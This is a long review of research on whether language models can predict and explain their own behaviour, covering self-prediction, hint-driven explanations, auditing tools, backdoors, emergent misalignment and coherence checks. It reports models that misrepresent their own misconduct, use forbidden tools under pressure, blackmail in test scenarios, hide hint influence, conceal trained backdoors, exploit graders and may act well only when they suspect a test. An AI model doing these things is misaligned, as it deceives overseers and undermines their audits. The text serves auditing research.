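In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models' stated preferences among entities predicted their behaviour in other tasks. All five gave donation advice that favoured the entities they preferred, and refused more often to recommend donations to those they preferred less. On a question-answering test, two models were slightly more accurate for preferred entities, one showed the reverse, and two showed no clear effect. On complex tasks where the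 models acted as agents, preferences made no detectable difference. Stated preferences predicted advice, which is close in form to the original questions, better than they predicted task performance.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to separate questions to estimate how much they cared about their own payoff, a partner's payoff, equality and the environment. It then used these estimates to predict the models' choices in the final round of a game, when there were no later rounds to plan for. The most consistent mismatch between the predictions and the choices concerned the model's own payoff.

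### Why a questionnaire cannot certify an agent

Blandfort and Pawar's test of forbidden tools shows the danger of relying on such answers for safety. In this test, an agent has a safe tool and a forbidden one that works equally well, and faces rising pressure to use the forbidden one. Given a description of the situation, every model said essentially that it would never use the forbidden tool. In the final test, three of the twelve entries never did, but the other nine used it at an average rate of about 42%. Because the models' answers were so similar, they could not be used to tell which models would avoid the forbidden tool.

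Giving models more detail did not solve the problem. In the scenarios about blackmail, leaks and letting someone die, models could read the whole opening situation, including the system prompt and all the emails, and still put their own chance of misconduct near zero. Some of them had measured misconduct rates as high as 85% in the lethal scenarios. These tests are deliberately extreme, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, but the models were predicting their behaviour in these same scenarios.

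An agent's behaviour also depends on things that a questionnaire leaves out, such as tool results and pressure that builds over many steps. A model may answer a question about the opening situation sincerely and still act differently forty steps later. Direct tests have a weakness too, because a model might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested, and Blandfort and Pawar note that their controls cannot detect this. That is a reason to improve the tests, since a written denial from the same model would not make up for this weakness.

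### Does a model know which model it is?

If models describe assistants in general, they may do so partly because they are unsure which assistant they are. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models to name themselves without a system prompt identifying them. They could name their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or their place in the range. They also judged their own ability poorly. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on an index of general capability, and recent models tended to underestimate themselves.

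Variengien then let the models search the web and write code to test themselves, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the changes came from a model working out its training cutoff and concluding that it must have been released later. The experiments were quick, but the result fits Blandfort and Pawar's account, in which models base their idea of themselves largely on what they have read about earlier systems.

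Models sometimes get even their own family wrong. *Some models don't identify with their official name* surveyed 102 models and found that 36 named a different model on at least one prompt. Kimi K2.5, for example, introduced itself as Claude. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that models were also poor at recognising their own writing, which is a separate skill. When asked which model had written a text, they mostly guessed GPT or Claude, partly because they associated those names with good writing.

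A model can predict its own behaviour without being told its name. The name would let it use published facts about itself, but an outside observer could use those too. Supplying names did not help much when Blandfort and Pawar gave six models the names of all six and asked them to predict each one's exam performance. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.16 with the measured results when models predicted their own performance and 0.15 when they predicted another's.

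## Whether a model knows which inputs change its behaviour

In Ping and colleagues' trials, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B gave up correct answers about twice as often when the person disputing them claimed to be a physician. An operator could ask the model, "Would you have kept your answer if the user had not claimed to be a physician?" To answer correctly, the model must know how its behaviour depends on its input, not just how often it gives in overall.

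If the influential input is easy to see, such as a claim by the user, an auditor can check the model's answer by editing the prompt and running it again. But training can also leave a model with a *trigger*, a word or topic that sets off behaviour the model otherwise never shows. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger doesn't know what to edit, so the model's own account of it would be much more useful, though also much harder to check.

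### Testing an explanation with an edited prompt

The usual test for visible inputs is *counterfactual simulatability*, which counts an explanation as good if it helps an observer predict how the model would answer an edited prompt. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and explains that the applicant's income is too low. The observer should expect it to approve the same applicant with a higher income. If the model rejects that application too, the explanation was misleading, however sensible it sounded. The test doesn't require knowing what happened inside the model.

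A *planted-hint test* uses an edit whose effect is easy to measure. The tester adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and runs the model with and without it. If the model chooses B only when the hint is there, the hint caused the answer, and a truthful explanation should mention it. Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to such tests in 2023.

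Models usually don't mention a hint that changed their answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked two of Alibaba's Qwen models to explain answers that a hint had caused. Qwen3-8B cited the hint for 9% of exam questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B for 38%. On moral questions where the hint was the user's own opinion, neither model cited it more than 1% of the time.

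A model should also avoid blaming a hint that made no difference. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, combine the two requirements in one score:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false positive rate))

Recall is the share of hint-driven answers that a reader of the model's reasoning correctly identifies. The false positive rate is the share of other answers that the reader wrongly attributes to the hint. The score is zero if the reasoning always names the hint as the cause of the answer or never does.

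Hase and Potts also trained models to mention a hint's influence in their reasoning. A second model read the first model's reasoning on a hinted question and predicted what the first model would answer without the hint. When the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to mention the hint's influence, and training made the rewritten version more likely. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, this raised recall from 12% to 87%, with a false positive rate below 3%.

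In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and adds that they think it wasn't a big deal. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reasoned that the act was minor and agreed with the user. After training, it reasoned that the act was wrong but that it would adjust its answer to fit the user's opinion. The model still deferred to the user, but the training was meant only to make its reasoning disclose this.

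The improvement was narrow, though. Training raised G-mean from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. Hase and Potts also tried more varied edits, such as asking the same question about different things. Training raised the simulator's accuracy on these by only about 2 points, compared with gains of about 35 points in G-mean on planted hints. On two of the four data sets, the small gain came from more consistent answers rather than more informative reasoning. Training on hints did not improve results on the varied edits either. A model can therefore learn to detect and report hints without learning much about what else influences its answers.

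### Finding the smallest change that matters

A harder question for a model is what would have to be different for it to decide otherwise. The model is given an action and must identify the nearest condition that would produce it, whereas most self-predictions go from a condition to an action.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether seven models knew which inputs would change their behaviour. In one task, a model judged whether a house was worth more than $1.5 million from its floor area and the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The data set contained all 1,600 combinations of these features, so the researchers could collect the model's decision on every possible house and see exactly where its decisions changed. They then asked the model to alter a house so that the model would reverse its decision, and tested the altered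 house in a new conversation.

When the researchers asked for any change that would flip the decision, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 described the largest house in the data set 46% of the time when asked to turn a cheaper house into an expensive one. Such answers are true but don't help anyone understand the model's decision, much like telling a patient that their risk of heart disease would be low if they were very young and had perfect blood pressure.

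When the researchers asked for the *smallest* change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On a similar task about people's incomes, the share of changes that flipped the decision fell from 97% to 36%. On average across all tasks, the models found an exact smallest change 15% of the time, and no model did so more than 32% of the time on any task.

Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler explanations for these failures. Unstable decisions were not the cause, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, since 91% of its failed changes on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. A failure to understand distance was not the cause either, since o3 always correctly picked the closest of four houses. The models may have failed because they did not try to predict their own decisions. In 30 samples, DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning never addressed what it would decide about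 the altered house, and often described the decision as though another model would make it. But telling it to predict its own decisions step by step raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

### Explanations that do help an observer

A year later, Mayne and other colleagues reported a more positive result. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on seven kinds of yes-or-no question, including whether a patient has heart disease and whether an employee will leave. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

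normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises the observers' accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalized gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%, because the explanation removes 30% of their mistakes. All 18 models' explanations raised accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, for normalized gains of 11% to 37%.

The average doesn't show that between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry straight on and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Its explanation gave a principle it did not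 follow and didn't mention the sex of the people killed, which changed its answer.

Some errors are unavoidable because models answer partly at random. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of explanations often ignore this, and that a single run is not definitive evidence. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect for two models by calculating how well an observer would do if it always knew the model's most likely answer. Such an observer would have achieved a gain of 78% for one model and 91% for the other, but the explanations achieved only about 35% for each, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

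To test whether these explanations draw on self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. The table shows the normalized gains.

| Models that gave the answers | With their own explanations | With other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
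| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better than the substitutes in every family, which is evidence of privileged access. But the advantage was small, since the substitutes achieved 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of an explanation's value therefore came from content that any good model could have written after seeing the question and the answer.

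### Why both results can hold

The two experiments require different amounts of knowledge. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for men aged 54 and over, and explains one decision by saying that the patient's age counted against him. An observer can use this to predict that the model would give a much younger patient a better result. The direction of the effect is often enough for such predictions. The model can give this explanation without knowing that its threshold lies between 53 and 54, but it would need to know that to find the smallest change that flips the decision.

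The observer in the 2026 experiment also had more help than the model in the 2025 experiment, which had to search for the right edit itself. The observer was given the edited question and the model's first answer, and could use its own general knowledge. The positive result is also a modest average, since even the best explanations left about two-thirds of the observers' mistakes uncorrected.

The gain also depended on the topic, averaging 43% for diabetes and only 6% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. An earlier paper, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), similarly concluded that faithfulness depends heavily on the model and the data set. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model that explains its medical predictions well will explain its moral choices well.

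### Finding causes that nobody planted

Planted hints and tables of patient data are tidy. In ordinary conversations, a prompt may contain hundreds of details, any of which could be responsible for an odd answer. To study such cases, Karvonen and colleagues built *CHIVE* (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system of AI agents that works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
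2. **Screen.** An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising that behaviour in a single response.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how the behaviour rate changes. It repeats this up to about 15 times with different edits.
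4. **Verify.** A separate judge reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a computer program that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a whole number from zero up to one less than its first input, then adds its second input. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma said that it returns 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Further edits narrowed down the cause:

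| Version of the prompt | Share of responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| Original, with inputs named max and min | 87% |
| Inputs named upper and lower | 57% |
| Inputs named range and offset | 20% |
| Inputs named a and b | 3% |
| Original names, with the rest of the program removed | 93% |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what each input does | 73% |

Names that suggest limits mislead Gemma, the surrounding program makes no difference, and even an explicit comment barely helps. Rereading the conversation would not have established these facts about how Gemma's behaviour depends on its context.

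Visible reasoning does not always reveal such causes. In another investigation, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, citing the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into *counterfactual claims* for another model to judge. Each claim is that a particular edit would change a behaviour rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discarded claims in between to reduce errors from sampling. If both rates are near 50%, the difference between two measurements of 30 responses each has a standard error of about 13 points, so a measured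 change of 30 points could easily be a real change of 20 or 40. The false claims are hard to dismiss because they describe edits that the investigator thought promising enough to try.

Filters then removed claims whose cause was vague, whose effect did not recur, or whose edit changed several things at once. For Gemma, this filtering and some balancing of true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. The remaining claims therefore concern behaviour with fairly clear causes, which should make them easier to judge than claims about a random selection of odd behaviour.

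### Training a model to judge the effects of edits

To test whether a model can learn which edits would change its behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about itself and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Each model read one of its own conversations and a claim about an edit, then answered yes or no. The researchers then tested both models on planted hints, which they had not used in training. The table shows each model's approximate accuracy, calculated from the published error rates, in predicting whether removing the hint would change its answer. Guessing would score 50%. The last column is for Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations as an outsider.

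| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's moral opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, hint on an exam question | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's moral opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hint on an exam question | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, the small model answered yes nearly every time and the large one nearly always answered no. Both improved with training, though the large model still answered yes too rarely. They also improved on new claims of the kind used in training, including claims from simulated safety tests, which differed from the ordinary conversations in the training data. This improvement was broader than what Hase and Potts found, since their training did not transfer between planted hints and other edits. The experiments are not directly comparable, because Hase and Potts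 trained models to write more informative reasoning, while Karvonen and colleagues trained them to answer a yes-or-no question.

However, the trained models did not seem to use any special knowledge of themselves. On new claims, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on their behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also ran the cross-prediction test that Binder and colleagues introduced. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then repeated the test with claims about Llama. In both cases, the model learning about itself did no better than the other model.

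This null result conflicts with a 2026 paper by Li and colleagues, who found a self-advantage on planted hints using the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or may take more training to appear on a more varied task, because both models must first learn how the target generally behaves. The advantage in Mayne and colleagues' 2026 experiment is easier to reconcile with the null result. It was only 2 to 4 points, and each model wrote a free-form explanation, often with access to the reasoning that had produced its answer.

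Training models to write explanations worked less well than training them to judge edits. Karvonen and colleagues gave several models an explanation from one of the Qwen models and asked them to judge claims about the Qwen model's behaviour. Before training, the explanations did not help, whereas Mayne and colleagues found that explanations did. The results probably differ because CHIVE selects surprising behaviour. A sensible explanation helps when a model predicts heart disease, because the sensible reasons are often the real ones, but it is likely to be wrong when a model misreads a function because of its variable names. After training, the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they described specific effects confidently and were often wrong.

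### Do activation readers help?

A model's activations might show which input mattered even if the model cannot identify it in its answers. Karvonen and colleagues gave an outside predictor three tools that turn activations into text or labelled features: activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. The predictor read the conversation and estimated the probability that claims about Gemma were true, with or without one of the tools. The scores measure how often it gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

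| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools also didn't help with claims about Qwen3-8B.

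The tools usually picked up both the detail that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they rarely connected the two. Among 479 true claims about Gemma, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only three. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on a streaming site, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's output described famous streamers, of whom xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The predictor had judged this claim correctly without the autoencoder.

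The predictor could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. The result is therefore not evidence against methods that intervene inside the network. It also matters little to an auditor who can edit the prompt and rerun the model, which is more reliable than any prediction. Tools that read activations would be most valuable where no clean edit exists, such as when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so. Their failure on easier questions is a reason to be cautious about using them on these harder ones.

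### Behaviour left by training

When a behaviour comes from training, there may be nothing in the conversation to edit. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as writing insecure code or making risky choices, without describing the behaviour in words. Afterwards, the models could often describe it, even with no examples in the prompt. The researchers called this *behavioural self-awareness*.

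They also trained models with a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. These models could sometimes tell that they had a backdoor even when the trigger was absent, but by default they could not say what the trigger was. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) report in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* that Wang and colleagues later found self-awareness to be much weaker when a narrow trigger hides the behaviour.

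Fine-tuning may make triggers hard to name because it usually teaches a model to write responses to users' messages, not the messages themselves. If a trigger occurs only in users' messages, the model learns to react to it but not to produce it. Naming a trigger also requires working back from a behaviour to the input that causes it. Models did this poorly in Mayne and colleagues' 2025 experiment, even though they had access to every possible input.

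### Models that describe themselves as harmful

In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on narrow data, such as insecure code, begins to behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tests whether such models can detect this change in themselves. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, then tried to reverse the misalignment by fine-tuning the same models on correct answers or secure code.

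At each stage, they measured how harmful the model's responses were, how often it preferred harmful options in hypothetical situations, and how harmful it considered itself. The table gives averages over the three sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original models scored close to zero.

| Stage | Harmful responses | Harmful preferences | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
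| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 versions of the models, the self-ratings tracked harmful responses with a rank correlation of 0.79. This is a much closer match than Blandfort and Pawar found for ordinary models, but this test was easier because it compared versions of a model before and after a drastic change, rather than small differences between situations.

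The trivia results have another possible explanation, because fine-tuning taught those models to give wrong answers. If the original model would correctly call itself harmless, a model that answers everything wrongly would call itself harmful without knowing anything about its own behaviour. Training on correct answers would then reverse the effect. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge the more general possibility that describing itself as misaligned is just another behaviour a model learns. The wrong-answer explanation fits the code models less well, because their training contained no false statements about the world, and their self-ratings rose less. The generic-subject control would help because a misaligned model's self-rating is weak evidence of self-awareness if the model also calls AI systems in general harmful.

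The repaired trivia models are the most worrying case for an auditor. They rated themselves at 0.14, but their responses still scored 0.43 for harmfulness. The gap came mainly from the two smaller models, since the largest model's response score had fallen to 0.18. The response score also counts only the most harmful of ten attempts at each prompt, so it would overstate how harmful a model typically is. Even so, a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the repair more successful than it was.

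### Adapters that make models report

Models often deny or fail to mention a hidden behaviour when asked. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each to have a known behaviour. They then trained a single *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, that made each copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach this adapter to a new fine-tuned copy of the same model and ask the copy what is unusual about its behaviour.

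The adapter was tested on 56 models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours and not to confess them. An AI investigator that could use the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best method. The investigator had ten guesses for each model, and any correct guess counted as a success.

The adapter was better at revealing behaviours than causes. Shenoy and colleagues also tested it on nine models that refused harmful requests in plain English but answered them when they were written in a secret code. A summary of the adapter's reports identified the willingness to help with harmful requests 58% of the time, but the reports never mentioned the code. Another model had been trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. The adapter revealed 16 of 52 related habits in that model but not the aim that connected them.

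Kutsyk and Zieliński instead trained a separate adapter for each model they audited. Their method finds the difference between the model's activations on its fine-tuning data and on ordinary prompts, then trains the adapter to keep that difference active while the model answers questions about itself. They tested it on seven models with hidden behaviours, such as switching to French after a rare code word or adding poisonous ingredients to fish recipes, and on one model with no hidden behaviour. They asked each model 100 general questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the target behaviour.

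Their method averaged 66%, compared with 39% for Shenoy and colleagues' adapter. The older adapter was also inconsistent. It succeeded on every question for a model that inserted French phrases into English answers, but on none for the model that switched to French entirely. When it failed, it usually named a behaviour the model did not have. These false reports made up 59% of its answers, compared with 29% for the new method.

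These success rates count the best of five answers, so they overstate how reliable a single answer is. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being right, about 67% of questions will count as successes. An auditor who did not already know the hidden behaviour would have to work out which reports were true.

There is good evidence that the reports depend on what the model has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained adapters for five stages in the training of the model that learned to switch to French. When the model still rarely responded to the code word, at most 8% of questions produced a correct report. Once it responded reliably, more than 50% did. The model's training data was available throughout, so the adapter should have succeeded at every stage if it had only been repeating what was in the data.

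However, an answer counted as correct if it described the behaviour, for example by saying that the model switches to French, even if it did not mention the code word. The test therefore shows that a model can report a behaviour that depends on a trigger, but not that it knows the trigger. Such a report can still help an auditor, because it suggests what to look for in the training data or in responses to varied prompts.

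### From implanted quirks to natural behaviour

Most of the successes with hidden behaviour involve quirks that researchers had implanted, and some of this success may not carry over to behaviour that develops in ordinary training or use. Karvonen and colleagues found that none of their three activation readers helped auditors with the natural behaviour in CHIVE, although all three had helped find implanted behaviour in earlier work. They attribute the difference to narrow fine-tuning, which leaves conspicuous traces, such as a concept that appears in the activations but nowhere in the prompt. Natural behaviour is usually caused by an ordinary detail of the prompt, so nothing looks out of place.

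Shenoy and colleagues found a similar weakening in a more direct comparison. When they implanted a behaviour after training the adapter, it reported the behaviour in 22% to 26% of its answers. When the behaviour was already in the model they made all the training copies from, the rate fell to between 8% and 10%, compared with zero without an adapter. Developers usually worry about a new model as a whole rather than one recent change to it, so the lower rate is probably the better guide.

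*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, by Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), uses more natural conditions. They downloaded 213 models that other people had fine-tuned, often for purposes unrelated to safety, and measured how each model's responses to 1,523 harmful requests differed from the original model's. They then trained adapters to make the models report whether they had become safer or riskier in each of 13 categories, such as violence or cyberattacks. The adapters also worked to some extent on models and categories that were not used in training.

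This suggests that models can learn to report unintended side effects. But the reports concern broad categories of request and a change from a known starting point. An auditor could not learn from them that a variable name, a position in a list or a user's profession had changed a particular answer. The most dependable way to find that out is still to edit the prompt and run the model again.

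## Checking a model's answers for coherence with one another

An auditor who cannot edit the prompt and run the model again can still ask the model several related questions about a situation and check whether the answers could all be true together. This test of *coherence* needs no measurements of behaviour. Forecasting researchers use it because it lets them evaluate forecasts before the outcomes are known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built 3,000 checks from questions about events up to 2028, which let them compare AI forecasters years in advance.

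### Five rules

Take a dispute chosen at random from all those in which a user challenged an assistant's correct answer. Let E mean that the user was an expert and G that the assistant gave in. An auditor can get a long way with five rules:

1. Complements: P(G) + P(¬G) = 1. An assistant cannot give in 30% of the time and hold firm 80% of the time.
2. Rewording: P(G) = P(G′) if G and G′ describe the same thing. The answer should not depend on whether the question says "give in" or "drop your answer".
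3. Conjunction: P(E ∧ G) is at most the smaller of P(E) and P(G), and at least P(E) + P(G) − 1. If the assistant gives in to somebody in 20% of disputes, it cannot give in to an expert in 30% of them.
4. Product rule: P(E ∧ G) = P(E) × P(G|E).
5. Total probability: P(G) = P(E) × P(G|E) + P(¬E) × P(G|¬E).

Suppose an assistant estimates that 40% of the users who dispute its answers are experts, and that it gives in to 50% of experts and 10% of other users. These estimates imply an overall rate of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26%. If it estimates its overall rate at 10%, that answer is 16 points too low to fit the others. A check that only requires the overall rate to lie within the range of the two groups' rates would miss this, because 10% is at the bottom of that range.

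Since 10% and 26% are two estimates of the same rate, at least one of them must be off by 8 percentage points or more, whatever the true rate is. The contradiction does not show which answer is wrong. An overall rate of 10% would be right if the assistant never met an expert, or if it gave in to experts no more often than to anyone else. If the 26% is off, so is at least one of the three answers used to calculate it.

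### From contradictory answers to a sure loss

The classic argument for these rules treats degrees of belief as betting prices. An agent that gives an event a probability of 0.4 should consider 0.4 a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, all at prices the agent considers fair, on which the agent loses money overall whatever the outcome.

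Suppose the assistant's answers are P(E) = 0.4, P(G|E) = 0.5 and P(E ∧ G) = 0.1. The product rule requires 0.2 for the last of these, so the assistant is selling tickets on the conjunction too cheaply. The auditor makes three bets with it about one past dispute:

- The auditor buys a ticket on E ∧ G for 0.1. It pays 1 if the user was an expert and the assistant gave in.
- The auditor sells a conditional bet on G given E for 0.5. It pays 1 if the assistant gave in to an expert and nothing if it held firm against one. If the user was not an expert, the auditor refunds the price.
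- The auditor sells half a ticket on E for 0.2. It pays 0.5 if the user was an expert.

The table shows the auditor's gains and losses.

| Bet | Expert, gave in | Expert, held firm | Not an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the conjunction | +0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sells the conditional bet | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Sells half a ticket on E | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Total | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

If the auditor sells P(G|E) tickets on E, the profit is P(E) × P(G|E) − P(E ∧ G) whatever happens. If the conjunction were overpriced, the auditor would reverse all three bets. The dispute must be in the past so that the assistant cannot influence the outcome.

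The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that the probabilities stated for a finite set of events are consistent with some probability distribution if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them (as stated in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar, 2026). So an auditor who searches every possible combination of bets and finds none that guarantees a profit knows that the answers are coherent. The assistant does not need to own or care about money, since the bets are only a way of calculating whether its answers can all be right.

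### Measuring the size of a contradiction

Stated probabilities almost never fit together perfectly, so auditors need to know how large a contradiction is. Andrews and Sarkar measure it by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee with total stakes of 1:

profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses the stakes that maximize profit in the worst outcome.

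For the assistant whose answers put giving in at 30% and holding firm at 80%, the best plan is to stake 0.5 against each, for a sure profit of 0.05. Andrews and Sarkar prove that this profit is also the smallest amount by which the answers would have to move to become coherent, measured by the answer that moves furthest. Here, moving both answers by 5 points gives 25% and 75%.

Paleka and colleagues imagine a trader who bets against a market maker whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. For an event x and its complement, with stated probabilities F(x) and F(¬x), the guaranteed profit is

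V = −2 ln( √(F(x) × (1 − F(¬x))) + √((1 − F(x)) × F(¬x)) )

Answers of 50% and 60% give V = 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. Answers of 1% and 89% also miss a total of 100% by 10 points, but give V = 0.057. The logarithmic measure suits self-predictions better than the gap in points does, because models often predict rates of bad behaviour close to zero, where the difference between 1% and 11% is the difference between a rare failure and a common one.

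### Coherence about events in the world

Nearly all studies of these rules use questions about things other than the model itself. Paleka and colleagues, for example, used questions from prediction markets and news articles. On the market questions, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, failed 58% of the complement checks and 56% of the rewording checks. It failed 24% of the conjunction checks, which are easier to pass because they allow a range of answers.

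Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models on the next day's returns for individual stocks. Each model saw 60 days of past returns and gave probabilities for 14 related events, one per conversation. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Under the measure's second meaning, at least one of Mistral's answers would typically have to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. One of the remarks with the largest effect was a note in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of around 70%. A note that the user had drunk coffee that morning also had a measurable effect.

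Frontier models do better, though not uniformly. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on the law of total probability, using problems in which the model had to infer a hidden fact from records in the prompt. For example, the model might have to judge from a news source's track record whether it is careful, and then how likely its latest report is to be true. Each question went into a separate conversation. The *residual* is the gap between the direct answer and the one calculated from the model's other answers, in log-odds:

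r = logit P(direct) − logit P(calculated)

Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points. Residuals averaged 0.08 in size for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, but 0.37 for the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. The assistant that said 10% instead of 26% has a residual of −1.15, much larger in size than any of these averages. Every model was almost perfectly coherent on the simplest artificial problems, which stated every probability and required only a calculation. Residuals were larger on claims that combined several parts, and averaged 0.80 for Haiku when the prompt gave only verbal hints about how likely each part was. Even when a problem stated every probability, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes contradicted itself. Models that wrote more reasoning were not more coherent.

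Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate contradictions caused by wording from those that persist across wordings. If a model's residuals for one problem are −1.2, 0.9 and 0.3, its answers depend on the wording, and averaging more answers will help. If they are −1.2, −1.1 and −1.15, the contradiction is about the same in every wording. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average residual, 0.26, but GLM's came mostly from wording, while Gemini's had a clear persistent part. An auditor of self-predictions should separate the two in the same way before deciding that a model holds contradictory beliefs.

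Models can change their answers when a question is reworded, even if it has a known right answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, each asked in several equivalent forms. Overall accuracy barely changed between forms, but in some cases models switched between right and wrong answers on more than 23% of questions. A stable average rate therefore doesn't show that individual answers are stable.

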